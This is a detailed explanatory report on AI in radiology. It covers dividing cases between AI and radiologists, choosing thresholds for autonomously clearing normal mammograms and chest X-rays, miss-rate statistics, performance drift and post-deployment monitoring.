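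Retrospective comparison is simpler when AI replaces both readers, because it requires no assumptions about how radiologists would behave. On the usual measures, the Danish programme would have found fewer cancers with either AI system as the only reader. This is a good reason not to replace both readers with those versions, but it does not rule out using later ones. Developers update their systems often, and Freeman and colleagues warn that an evaluation may be out of date by the time it is published.

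A better result on stored images would still not show how many of the women flagged by AI alone had cancer. Lunit's system flagged thousands of Danish women whom the radiologists had cleared, and nobody can now examine them as they were when they were screened. Only a prospective study, in which doctors offer such women further tests, can show that.

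## Dividing cases between AI and radiologists

An AI system that does worse than radiologists overall may still outperform them on images it scores very high or very low. A hospital could therefore use each image's AI score to decide whether AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with AI should read it, an approach called delegation.

### Choosing the cheapest arrangement

Agarwal and colleagues used the readings from their chest X-ray experiment to work out which arrangement is best at each AI score. Their rule picks the one with the lowest total cost per case:

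total cost = m × expected diagnostic loss + cost of the radiologist's time

Here m is the dollar cost of a missed finding. The diagnostic loss counts a missed finding as 1 and a false alarm as about half that, a ratio the researchers inferred from the radiologists' follow-up recommendations. They put the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient, with or without AI, and treated the AI's output as free. The table applies the rule to invented losses.

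| AI score | Who reads | Expected loss, in missed findings per 100 cases | Total cost per case if m = $1,000 | Total cost per case if m = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | AI alone | 1 | $10 | $1 |
| Low | Radiologist alone | 2 | $30 | $12 |
| Low | Radiologist with AI | 1.5 | $25 | $11.50 |
| Middle | AI alone | 30 | $300 | $30 |
| Middle | Radiologist alone | 22 | $230 | $32 |
| Middle | Radiologist with AI | 25 | $260 | $35 |

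For low scores, AI alone is cheapest in both columns. For middle scores, the radiologist makes fewer errors, which justifies the $10 if a missed finding costs $1,000 but not if it costs $100.

In the real data on airspace opacity, AI would read almost every case alone if a missed finding cost less than $100. As that cost rises, more cases go to radiologists, but never more than 51%, and radiologists would read most of these without AI. A radiologist who reads every X-ray unaided takes 2.8 minutes per patient and makes errors equivalent to 12.4 missed findings per 100 cases. The most accurate division of cases would reduce these errors and also save $4.90 of the $10 per patient.

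If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own reading, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI. Even at a cost of $10,000 per missed finding, AI alone would still read 21% of cases, because a radiologist who saw its prediction would reach the same decision and the reading would only add cost. The case against assistance therefore depends on the updating errors described earlier, and might weaken if training could correct them.

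These shares also depend on the reference standard. CheXpert did less well when judged against the other participants' opinions, so a rule based on those opinions might give it fewer cases.

The analysis considers one finding at a time. In practice, AI may be confident that a patient has no opacity but unsure whether the heart is enlarged, so a radiologist would still have to look at the X-ray. If AI were confident about each of ten findings in 90% of patients, and its confidence about each finding were independent of the others, it would be confident about all ten in only 35% (0.9¹⁰). Screening mammography is better suited to delegation because the reader has one main question to answer.

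### How the best arrangement changes as AI improves

Agarwal and colleagues studied one AI system at one level of accuracy. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, used a mathematical model to ask what happens as AI gets better. They divide the effect of assistance into two parts:

benefit of assistance = marginal value of the AI's information − penalty for misusing it

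The marginal value is how much a perfect reasoner would improve by adding the AI's output to what the person already knows. The penalty is the loss when a real person combines the two imperfectly. Assistance does harm when the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

An AI system's marginal value can be very different from its accuracy on its own. Suppose a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it, using independent evidence, the probability is 83.1%. But if the AI uses the same X-ray as an expert, it may add almost nothing, however accurate it is.

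To measure this redundancy, the model treats the evidence about a patient as many small, independent clues. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the radiologist already has, so it measures overlap in information, not in errors. If the AI uses 100 clues and the radiologist already has 67 of them, λ is 0.67.

The model assumes that the person ignores the overlap and treats the AI's output as independent evidence. The task is to estimate a quantity, and the loss is the average squared error. The strength of each source is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so doubling the precision halves the variance. If p is the precision of what was known beforehand, h that of the person's evidence and a that of the AI's, the expected losses are:

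person alone: 1 ÷ (p + h)

AI alone: 1 ÷ (p + a)

person with AI: 1 ÷ (p + h + a) + 2λa ÷ (p + h + a)²

The last term is the added loss from overlap. It is zero if the person and the AI share no clues, and grows with λ. The table compares the three losses to show which arrangement is best. It sets p and h to 1, as in the examples that Amin and colleagues plot, so the AI is more precise than the person when a is above 1.

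| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (λ = 0.45) | Never | a below 1.55 | a above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (λ = 0.67) | a below 0.68 | a from 0.68 to 1.10 | a above 1.10 |
| High (λ = 0.85) | a below 1 | Never | a above 1 |

When less than half of the AI's information is redundant, even a weak system helps. With intermediate overlap, a weak system does harm because the person counts shared evidence twice, and the system helps only when a exceeds (p + h)(2λ − 1). The range in which assistance is best shrinks as overlap increases and disappears once λ reaches ½ + h ÷ (2(p + h)), or 0.75 in this example. Beyond that overlap, the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as a increases.

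At every level of overlap in the table, a sufficiently precise AI does best alone. Amin and colleagues call automation inevitable, but this conclusion assumes that AI keeps improving while people's use of it does not. A perfect Bayesian reader would allow for the overlap, so on average they would be at least as accurate with the AI as without it, and at least as accurate as the AI alone. Replacing such a reader would never improve accuracy, although the cost of their time could still justify it. The radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed did change how they used AI, but nobody knows whether they learned to allow for overlap.

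The thresholds cannot be applied directly to radiology. Amin and colleagues use an AI that reads the same X-ray as the expert to illustrate redundancy, but they leave measuring λ to future work. Their model also assumes that people weight the AI's output correctly for its precision, whereas the chest X-ray experiment found signs of automation neglect. λ can also change. An AI system that began to use the treating doctor's note would share more information with radiologists who already read that note, while training AI to predict what people miss, as Amin and colleagues suggest, would reduce the overlap.

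### Letting AI decide only when it is confident

The German company Vara tested delegation on mammograms. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used 1,193,197 examinations from eight German screening sites. The researchers developed an AI system with part of the data from six sites, then tested it on mammograms from other women at those sites and from women at the remaining two.

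Like the Vara system described earlier, this one has two thresholds and refers examinations that score between them to a radiologist. In the main version, the researchers set the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers in a separate set of examinations scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of healthy women scored below it. The table gives sensitivity, then specificity, in per cent.

| Who decides | Six development sites | Two new sites |
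|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 85.7 / 93.4 | 87.2 / 93.4 |
| AI alone | 84.2 / 89.5 | 84.6 / 91.3 |
| AI when confident, otherwise the radiologist | 89.7 / 93.8 | 89.8 / 94.3 |

AI alone was less accurate than the radiologist, but the combination was more accurate than either. At the new sites, the AI correctly cleared 63.0% of examinations without using the radiologist's decision. It did so well on the cases it kept because it could classify those most reliably. Its AUC was 0.982 on those cases and 0.951 on all cases.

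Changing the thresholds shifts the balance between missed cancers and false alarms. When AI cleared 73.8% of examinations at the new sites and used a stricter threshold for flagging cancer, sensitivity was 86.8% and specificity was 95.9%. When it cleared 44.5% and used a looser threshold, sensitivity rose to 93.3% and specificity fell to 91.0%.

The study included only cancers found at screening, and the additional cancers that AI caught were ones that one radiologist had missed and the other had found. The gain in sensitivity therefore does not mean that delegation would find more cancers than double reading.

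Leibig and colleagues also suggest that both readers could use the system. If it cleared 63% of examinations for each reader, radiologists would do about 74 readings per 100 women instead of 200. Replacing one reader with AI would leave them with 100 readings. But if both readers used the system, no radiologist would check the examinations it cleared, and the researchers say this arrangement needs a study that includes interval cancers.

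The results come from a simulation that combined the AI's confident classifications with decisions the radiologists had already made. In the product Leibig and colleagues describe, the radiologist makes the final decision. The software prefills a report for examinations it classifies as normal, and it shows a warning only if the radiologist has rated an examination it classifies as suspicious as harmless. The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept all of these suggestions. Vara funded the study and employed some of the researchers.

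### How people respond to the cases they receive

Both the chest X-ray analysis and the German simulation assume that radiologists would read their remaining cases the same way after AI took over the others. They might not, because delegation changes how common disease is among the cases they see.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a certain finding, and AI clears 600 patients, including six who have it. The finding is then present in 94 of the remaining 400, or 23.5%, up from 10% in the full set. If a radiologist sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, the probability of the finding is now 55%, compared with 31% in the full set, if the evidence is equally reliable in both groups. A radiologist who still assumed a starting probability of 10% would miss too many findings. The problem is smaller in the German design, because AI removes both the clearly normal and the clearly suspicious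 examinations. Cancer was about as common in the examinations left for the radiologist as in the whole population, though these cancers may have been harder to recognise.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method that allows for such responses. It relies on a curve, V(x), which gives the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing the AI's estimated probability of "yes", x. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, the AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide a case if that number exceeds V(x), and a person should otherwise. The researchers call V a sufficient statistic because a designer who knows it does not need to know why people respond as they do.

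The researchers tested the method on fact-checking, not radiology. In the first stage, 1,501 people recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from the language model GPT-4o. When GPT-4o gave a 50% probability that a statement was true, people were right 62% of the time, and their judgment clearly improved on GPT-4o's. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been more accurate if they had followed GPT-4o. The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of several arrangements, and then tested those arrangements on 2,000 other people.

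| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People with one of three AI probabilities (low, middle or high) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with AI | 75.1% | 74.9% |

AI alone would have judged 73.3% of the statements correctly. Dividing the statements between AI and people was more accurate. When AI handled the statements it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. A statistical formula that combined people's own probabilities with the AI's reached 75.3%, so a more elaborate arrangement could have improved accuracy very little.

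People also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was more certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. Their main mistake, however, was overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true.

The method's central assumption is that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI reports, which is unlikely if the person and the AI use the same evidence. A radiologist and an AI system look at the same image, so the assumption is less plausible in radiology than in the fact-checking experiment, where people's judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). Even there, the method underestimated how well people would do without AI, probably because the statements that were easy for AI were also easy for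 people. A hospital would therefore have to test any planned division directly.

The researchers also calculated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best division would still give people a substantial share of the statements, but it would be barely more accurate than AI alone. This fits Amin and colleagues' prediction that automation becomes more attractive as AI improves.

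### Separate roles in hospitals

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the chest X-ray experiment, and Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, have urged hospitals to separate the roles of AI and radiologists. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises their editorial in the journal Radiology, which describes three models:

- AI works first, for example by preparing a summary of the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
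- The radiologist interprets the images first, and AI then drafts the report or recommends follow-up.
- AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest.

Only the last of these, which they call case allocation, is delegation as this report uses the term. The other two divide the work on each patient, so a radiologist still looks at every image. A hospital could also switch between the three models, for instance by having AI review chest X-rays first overnight and doctors read first when teaching trainees. Rajpurkar and Topol preferred case allocation, according to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*.

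Rajpurkar later proposed a more specific version, described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. AI would read the cases it was confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they were unsure. The chest X-ray experiment gives this some support because assistance improved the readings of radiologists who had been unsure. But assistance made readings worse when the AI was uncertain, and most of the cases left for clinicians would be ones where it was uncertain. Showing the AI's output to an unsure radiologist might therefore do harm, unless the hospital let AI read alone only at the most extreme scores, which would leave radiologists some cases with fairly confident predictions.

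Radiologists could decide which cases to hand to the AI, instead of relying on the AI's score. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of delegation in general and shows that the AI system with the best overall accuracy may not be the best one to hand cases to. If travellers never let an AI agent book their business trips, for example, its developers should train it to do well on personal trips, even if it becomes worse at booking business ones. Letting radiologists choose the cases would save little time if they had to study each image before deciding.

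There is little evidence for any of these divisions in working hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review of 21 studies, found that 18 were retrospective and that none measured patient outcomes. It concluded that AI should continue to work under radiologists' supervision, and that doctors should not rule out a significant finding from a negative AI result alone. Rajpurkar and Topol also want hospitals to run pilot programmes first, measuring accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. They suggest that independent bodies could certify AI systems for clinical use, because the Food and Drug Administration does not normally assess how a product fits into a hospital's work.

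## How a system clears normal scans and how it is watched

When AI reports the scans it scores as most clearly normal, nobody looks at them. A hospital therefore has to decide in advance how many missed abnormalities it will accept and how it will notice if there are more.

### From image to report

The first step is to check that the system is allowed to read the examination. Vara's autonomous mode covers only organised screening, not patients with symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The images must also be complete and come from a scanner the software supports. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026), a commercial system failed to process about 2% of Swiss screening mammograms because of missing images or technical faults. The researchers also excluded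 4,256 examinations from one site because the software did not support the site's scanner for most of the study. Examinations that fail these checks need human readers.

The software then scores the images and compares the score with the operating point. If the score is below that point, an autonomous system issues a normal report. All other examinations go to one or more radiologists. In the London services where Kelly and colleagues tested Google's system, the AI typically finished about 18 minutes after the scan, while the first human reading came about two days later. Issuing normal reports automatically requires a link to the programme's records, which England's national breast screening software lacked at the time of the study.

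### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold clears more scans and saves more reading time, but it also clears more cancers. *Effect of artificial intelligence-based triaging of breast cancer screening mammograms* (Dembrower, Wåhlin and Liu, 2020) simulated this trade-off for 7,364 Swedish women, 547 of whom had breast cancer. The simulation gave the healthy women extra weight so that cancer was as rare as in ordinary screening. If no radiologist had read the lowest-scoring 60% of mammograms, the programme would have missed none of the cancers it detected at screening. It would have missed 0.3% of them at 70% and 2.6% at 80%.

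These figures call for caution because the 95% confidence interval for the loss at 70% extends to 4.3%, or about one detected cancer in 23. Ridley also reported in *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* that all the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines.

Other systems missed a larger share of the cancers. In the study of a million Norwegian examinations described earlier, the lowest-scoring 70% contained 1.8% of the screen-detected cancers. An earlier Norwegian study tested a different system on 122,969 examinations. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) reanalysed its results in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*. The table gives these results per 1,000 women screened.

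| Share of examinations cleared by AI | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 6.1 |
| 30% | 26 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 21 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 12 | 5.3 |

Here, clearing 70% of scans would have missed 13% of the detected cancers. A share that seems safe to clear with one system and population may therefore be unsafe with another.

If radiologists read the remaining scans as before, as these simulations assume, clearing scans cannot raise sensitivity or lower specificity. Judging whether the exchange is worthwhile requires deciding how many avoided false alarms are worth one missed cancer. Fan and colleagues used 162, a figure earlier researchers had inferred from how American radiologists read mammograms.

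They applied it to an American simulation in which AI cleared 19.3% of examinations. Sensitivity fell from 90.6% to 90.1%, and specificity rose from 93.5% to 94.2%. Among 10,000 women, 70 of them with cancer, this would mean about 70 fewer false alarms and 0.35 more missed cancers, or roughly 200 false alarms avoided for each additional cancer missed. That is slightly better than 162, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The calculation leaves out the value of radiologists' time, and saving that time is the main reason for clearing scans.

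Error overlap makes double reading less useful, but it makes clearing scans safer. Suppose a radiologist would find 850 of 1,000 cancers, and AI clears 50 of the 1,000. If their misses are independent, the radiologist would have found about 42 of those 50. If the radiologist would have missed all 50 anyway, clearing them loses nothing. In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved for several common statistical models that clearing works best when AI and radiologists give similar scores to patients with disease and dissimilar scores to healthy ones. An AI system that makes a good second reader because it finds different cancers may therefore be a poor choice for clearing scans.

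*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that using AI to sort examinations left cancer detection almost unchanged. But each study used a threshold chosen to preserve the programme's past sensitivity, so the result partly reflects that choice.

### Why negative predictive value misleads

When disease is rare, almost any system that clears patients will have a high negative predictive value, which is the share of cleared patients who are healthy. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, 65 of them with cancer, a system that cleared 6,000 at random would clear about 39 women with cancer and still score 99.35%.

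Two other figures are more useful. The first is the number of misses per 1,000 cleared scans, which contains the same information as the negative predictive value but is easier to compare with the rate of cancer among all patients. The second is the share of all cancers that were in cleared scans. The table gives both, calculated from data in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026), in which Bernstein, Chung and colleagues applied Mirai, an open-source model that estimates cancer risk, to 114,229 American mammograms. Doctors diagnosed cancer within a year in 864 cases.

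| Examinations cleared | Negative predictive value | Cancers cleared | Misses per 1,000 cleared | Share of all cancers cleared | Cleared cancers that radiologists had found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.97% | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3% | 2 |
| 36% | 99.88% | 49 | 1.2 | 5.7% | 30 |
| 56% | 99.81% | 123 | 1.9 | 14.2% | 75 |
| 75% | 99.74% | 223 | 2.6 | 25.8% | 141 |
| 100% | 99.24% | 864 | 7.6 | 100% | 716 |

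From the first row to the fourth, the negative predictive value falls by less than 0.25 percentage points, while the share of cancers cleared rises from almost none to a quarter. The last column is the fairest measure of harm because it leaves out the cleared cancers that radiologists would also have missed. Bernstein and colleagues intended the figures to illustrate a method, not to recommend Mirai or any threshold.

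The 75% threshold comes from Youden's index, a common statistical rule that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. It is a poor rule for clearing scans. These data contained 131 healthy examinations for every one with cancer, so under this rule, missing one more cancer is justified whenever it saves more than 131 readings. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimates one minute per reading, which makes 131 readings just over two hours' work.

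Negative predictive values from different hospitals are also hard to compare, because they depend on how common abnormalities are. Reported rates of abnormality on chest radiographs range from 1% to 20%, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. Suppose a system clears half of normal radiographs and 5% of abnormal ones, whatever the hospital. Its negative predictive value is 99.9% where 1% of patients have an abnormality and 97.6% where 20% do, so the misses per 1,000 cleared scans rise from 1 to 24.

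### How many cleared scans are enough

A system can have no misses in a trial even if its true miss rate is above zero. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of seeing no misses in n cleared scans is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3 ÷ n, the highest true miss rate compatible with zero observed misses at the 95% level. This result is called the rule of three.

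Zero misses among 460 cleared mammograms would therefore be compatible with a miss rate of 6.5 per 1,000, the same as the cancer rate among all the women in the example above. A system that cleared 460 mammograms at random would have a 5% chance of missing no cancers. Ruling out a miss rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cleared scans with no misses. With one miss, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and ruling out the same rate takes about 47,000 scans.

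The rule also assumes that every miss is found, but Fan and colleagues point out that women who are not recalled usually have no further tests. If follow-up finds only half the misses, the upper limit doubles to 6 ÷ n.

The miss rate also depends on which cancers count as misses. In the million Norwegian examinations, the lowest-scoring 70% contained about 1.5 screen-detected cancers per 10,000, so the system would have exceeded a limit of 1 in 10,000 even if only those cancers counted. Including interval cancers raises the figure to about 10 per 10,000. Researchers can measure the rate of screen-detected cancers by having radiologists read the scans that AI would clear, but counting interval cancers takes years of follow-up.

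### Performance drift

A threshold that worked in a trial may stop working if the AI system's accuracy changes after installation, which is called performance drift. New scanners, different patients and changes in diagnostic criteria can cause drift, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. In screening, extending the programme to new age groups can also cause it.

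Google's system ranked mammograms just as well in London in 2023 as on older images, with an AUC of 0.98 on both. But its scores had shifted upwards, so a threshold based on images from 2016 recalled too many women. After Kelly and colleagues changed the threshold, the AI's recall rate was still 6.7% at one service and 10.0% at the other, compared with 4.7% for the first reader at both. The AI's recall rate also differed between machines. On older images, it was 6.3% for women examined with one Hologic machine and 10.9% for those examined with a newer model.

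Blum and colleagues found larger differences between manufacturers. They first used a single threshold of 23 out of 100 for mammograms from three scanners, then chose the best threshold for each scanner by Youden's index.

| Scanner | Median AI score | Screen-detected cancers missed at 23 | Scanner's own threshold | Screen-detected cancers missed at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 2 of 62 | 37 | 4 of 62 |
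| GE | 8 | 2 of 20 | 30 | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 3 | 12 of 33 | 16 | 8 of 33 |

A separate threshold helped with the Philips scanner, but the AI still missed almost a quarter of the cancers. An executive at the company that makes the software told the researchers that its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues conclude that programmes may have to stop using AI on some scanners. The numbers of cancers are small, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same images they used to test them, which probably makes the separate thresholds look better than they are.

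When AI works alone, radiologists soon notice if its scores drift upward, because the system clears fewer scans and leaves them more work. If the scores drift downward, it clears more scans, including more with cancer, and the radiologists' work gets easier.

*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends testing each system on local data, adjusting its threshold if necessary, and monitoring the system after installation. The London experience suggests that the local data should also be recent.

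### Monitoring when nobody reads the scan

Hospitals often check radiologists' work through discrepancy audits, which compare readings to find disagreements. When AI reports a scan autonomously, there is no human reading to compare with the AI's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* therefore proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the scans that AI has cleared.

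Such samples are of little use when disease is rare. Suppose a mammography programme clears 30,000 examinations a year and radiologists read 5% of them, or 1,500. At the Norwegian rate of 1.5 detectable cancers per 10,000 cleared examinations, the radiologists would expect to find one cancer about every four or five years. If the rate rose tenfold, they would expect to find about two a year. Random audits work better for chest radiographs, where abnormalities are more common.

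Another approach is statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that sets limits on normal variation and treats anything outside them as a warning. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to apply it to medical AI. It can quickly detect changes in signals that do not require a diagnosis, such as the number of examinations cleared. If a site normally clears 600 of 1,000 examinations a week, chance alone will rarely take the number below 554 or above 646, so a jump to 700 would be clear within a week.

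A change in the number of cancers found takes much longer to detect. A site that finds five cancers per 1,000 examinations would need about 180,000 examinations, or about three and a half years at 1,000 a week, before a 10% fall in detection clearly exceeded chance variation (three standard deviations). Kelly and colleagues also found that the women attending varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to detect.

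Vara, which received European approval for autonomous reporting of normal mammograms in September 2026, credits the approval largely to its monitoring system, ATMON. According to Vara (2026), ATMON sets and monitors the operating point at each site and tracks changes in mammography equipment, system health and daily performance signals. If these signals move outside defined limits, the site returns to full reading by radiologists. In a longer post, Vara adds that ATMON also monitors cancer detection and recall rates. Vara did not give the limits in either announcement.

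This is more systematic than usual practice. Monitoring of radiology AI often relies on informal feedback, retrospective audits or reports of harm, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. ATMON should quickly detect a new scanner or a sudden shift in scores. But it cannot quickly detect a change that affects only a few cancers, such as lower scores for one type of tumour, because the share of examinations cleared would hardly move. Interval cancers would eventually reveal the problem, but they can take two or three years to appear, and a site that clears 500 women a week would clear about 52,000 in two years.

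Vara says ATMON draws on seven years of monitoring its AI in clinical use. But The Next Web pointed out that the company's main published study tested AI as an aid to radiologists, not autonomous reporting. When radiologists read every examination, their decisions provide a constant check on the AI, and that check is lost for examinations the AI clears on its own.

Returning to full reading also requires enough radiologists. If AI normally clears 60% of examinations, radiologists would suddenly have two and a half times as many to read. This may be manageable in Norway, where Hovda, Holen and Hofvind estimate that reading screening mammograms takes about 9% of breast radiologists' working time. A programme that had cut its staff after introducing AI would have more difficulty.

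### How radiologists read the remaining scans

If AI clears 6,000 of 10,000 women but none of the 65 with cancer, 1.6% of the women whose scans radiologists still read have cancer, up from 0.65%. This could change how radiologists read, because people tend to overlook things they rarely find. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did.

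Two studies found a similar pattern with mammograms. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of an American hospital over nine months. Six of its radiologists later read the same 100 in a laboratory. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists read 758 Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and compared their decisions with the original screening decisions.

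| Study and setting | Share with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy women wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, hospital | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Evans and colleagues, laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, original screening | As in ordinary screening | 39% | 2% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, study | 50% | 19% | 33% |

Readers seem to lower their threshold for suspicion when cancer is common, so they catch more cancers and raise more false alarms. But both studies compared real screening with an experiment, so the share of cancers was not the only difference. The readers in the Swedish experiment, for example, had no earlier mammograms for comparison. The rise from 1% to 50% is also far larger than clearing scans would produce.

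This uncertainty matters because better reading of the remaining scans could make up for some of the cancers that AI clears. At Bernstein and colleagues' 36% threshold, AI cleared 30 cancers that radiologists had found, while radiologists had missed 129 of the cancers it left for them. If radiologists now found 30% of those 129, they would find about 39 more cancers, which exceeds the 30 lost. But the 30% is hypothetical and looks optimistic. Cancer would become only slightly more common among the scans they read, rising from 0.76% to 1.1%, whereas in the study by Evans and colleagues, a rise from 1% to 50% reduced misses by 60%.

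Readers who become more suspicious also recall more women. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reported that cancer detection and recalls both rose by about 15% in a Spanish trial where radiologists read about a third of examinations. Other features of the trial may have contributed to these increases.

Extra recalls can cancel out the time saved, because assessing a recalled woman takes a radiologist about an hour. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind estimate that reading Norway's screening mammograms takes the equivalent of 6.5 full-time radiologists, so clearing 60% of them would save about 3.9. The saving would probably be somewhat smaller, since clearly normal mammograms are often the quickest to read. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional assessments would need 4.6 more radiologists.

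## Automatic reporting of normal chest radiographs

A chest radiograph can show dozens of findings, including a collapsed lung, a pacemaker and a rib that broke years ago. Before AI can report normal radiographs, somebody has to decide which of these findings make a radiograph abnormal. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that there is no consensus on this.

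### What counts as normal

The strictest definition of a normal radiograph allows no abnormal findings, not even old changes or unusual anatomy. A looser category, "unremarkable", also allows minor findings from a list that the researchers drew up in advance. A third definition requires only that nothing on the image needs action. Mansoor, Schmuecking and colleagues (2024) used this definition, which they call "no actionable disease", in *Large-Scale Study on AI's Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs*. But they intended a radiologist to review every case eventually, according to Radiology Business' *AI shows potential to reduce radiologists' chest X-ray workload*.

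The choice of definition can change a system's error rate more than tenfold. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (2024), Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues had three chest radiologists sort 1,670 radiographs from two Dutch hospitals into five categories. They then ran Lunit's chest system, which scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100, and treated a radiograph as normal if its highest score was below a threshold. They tried the company's recommended threshold, which is meant for finding abnormalities, and a more cautious one.

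| Radiologists' category | Example | Radiographs | Cleared at cautious threshold | Cleared at recommended threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No abnormality | 479 | 254 | 442 |
| Clinically irrelevant | Medical device | 332 | 45 | 202 |
| Clinically relevant | Enlarged heart | 339 | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent | Consolidation | 501 | 4 | 28 |
| Critical | Collapsed lung | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,670 | 314 | 753 |

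At the cautious threshold, 60 of the 314 cleared radiographs (19%) were errors if any finding counts as abnormal, 15 (5%) if clinically irrelevant findings are ignored, and four (1.3%) if only urgent and critical findings count.

Even the four urgent cases are debatable, because the three radiologists unanimously rated only one of them urgent, a mass near the root of the left lung that a CT scan confirmed. One radiologist disagreed on each of the other three, including a spot that earlier CT scans had identified as a stable lymph node. The researchers suggest that the system may have missed the mass because it checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. A system that checks for a fixed list of abnormalities can clear an abnormal radiograph if the abnormality is not on the list.

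Harmless findings instead cause false alarms. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* tested a system that flagged 112 of 458 normal radiographs. Nipple shadows caused some of these false alarms, and others may have come from old rib fractures or long-standing nodules that radiologists saw no need to mention. The Dutch researchers, by contrast, classed old rib fractures as clinically relevant.

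A patient with a normal chest radiograph may still need further tests. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, for example, may need a CT scan, but an AI system that receives only the image cannot recommend one.

### ChestLink in Danish hospitals

The best-known system for this task is ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit. It has had European approval to report without a radiologist since March 2022, according to AuntMinnie. Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested it on the radiographs of 1,529 adults from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023). Two chest radiologists provided the reference standard, and a third settled disagreements. They used the strict definition, so even an unremarkable finding made a radiograph abnormal.

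| Radiographs | ChestLink flagged | The original report described as abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| All abnormal | 1,090 of 1,100 (99.1%) | 779 of 1,078 (72.3%) |
| Critical | 616 of 617 (99.8%) | 558 of 597 (93.5%) |

ChestLink cleared 120 of the 429 normal radiographs (28%), or 7.8% of all radiographs in the study. It also cleared ten abnormal ones.

The comparison with the original reports makes ChestLink look better than it is. ChestLink achieved its high sensitivity partly by flagging 309 normal radiographs. Radiologists also tend to leave harmless findings out of their reports, and this study would count such an omission as a miss. This objection applies less to the figures for critical findings.

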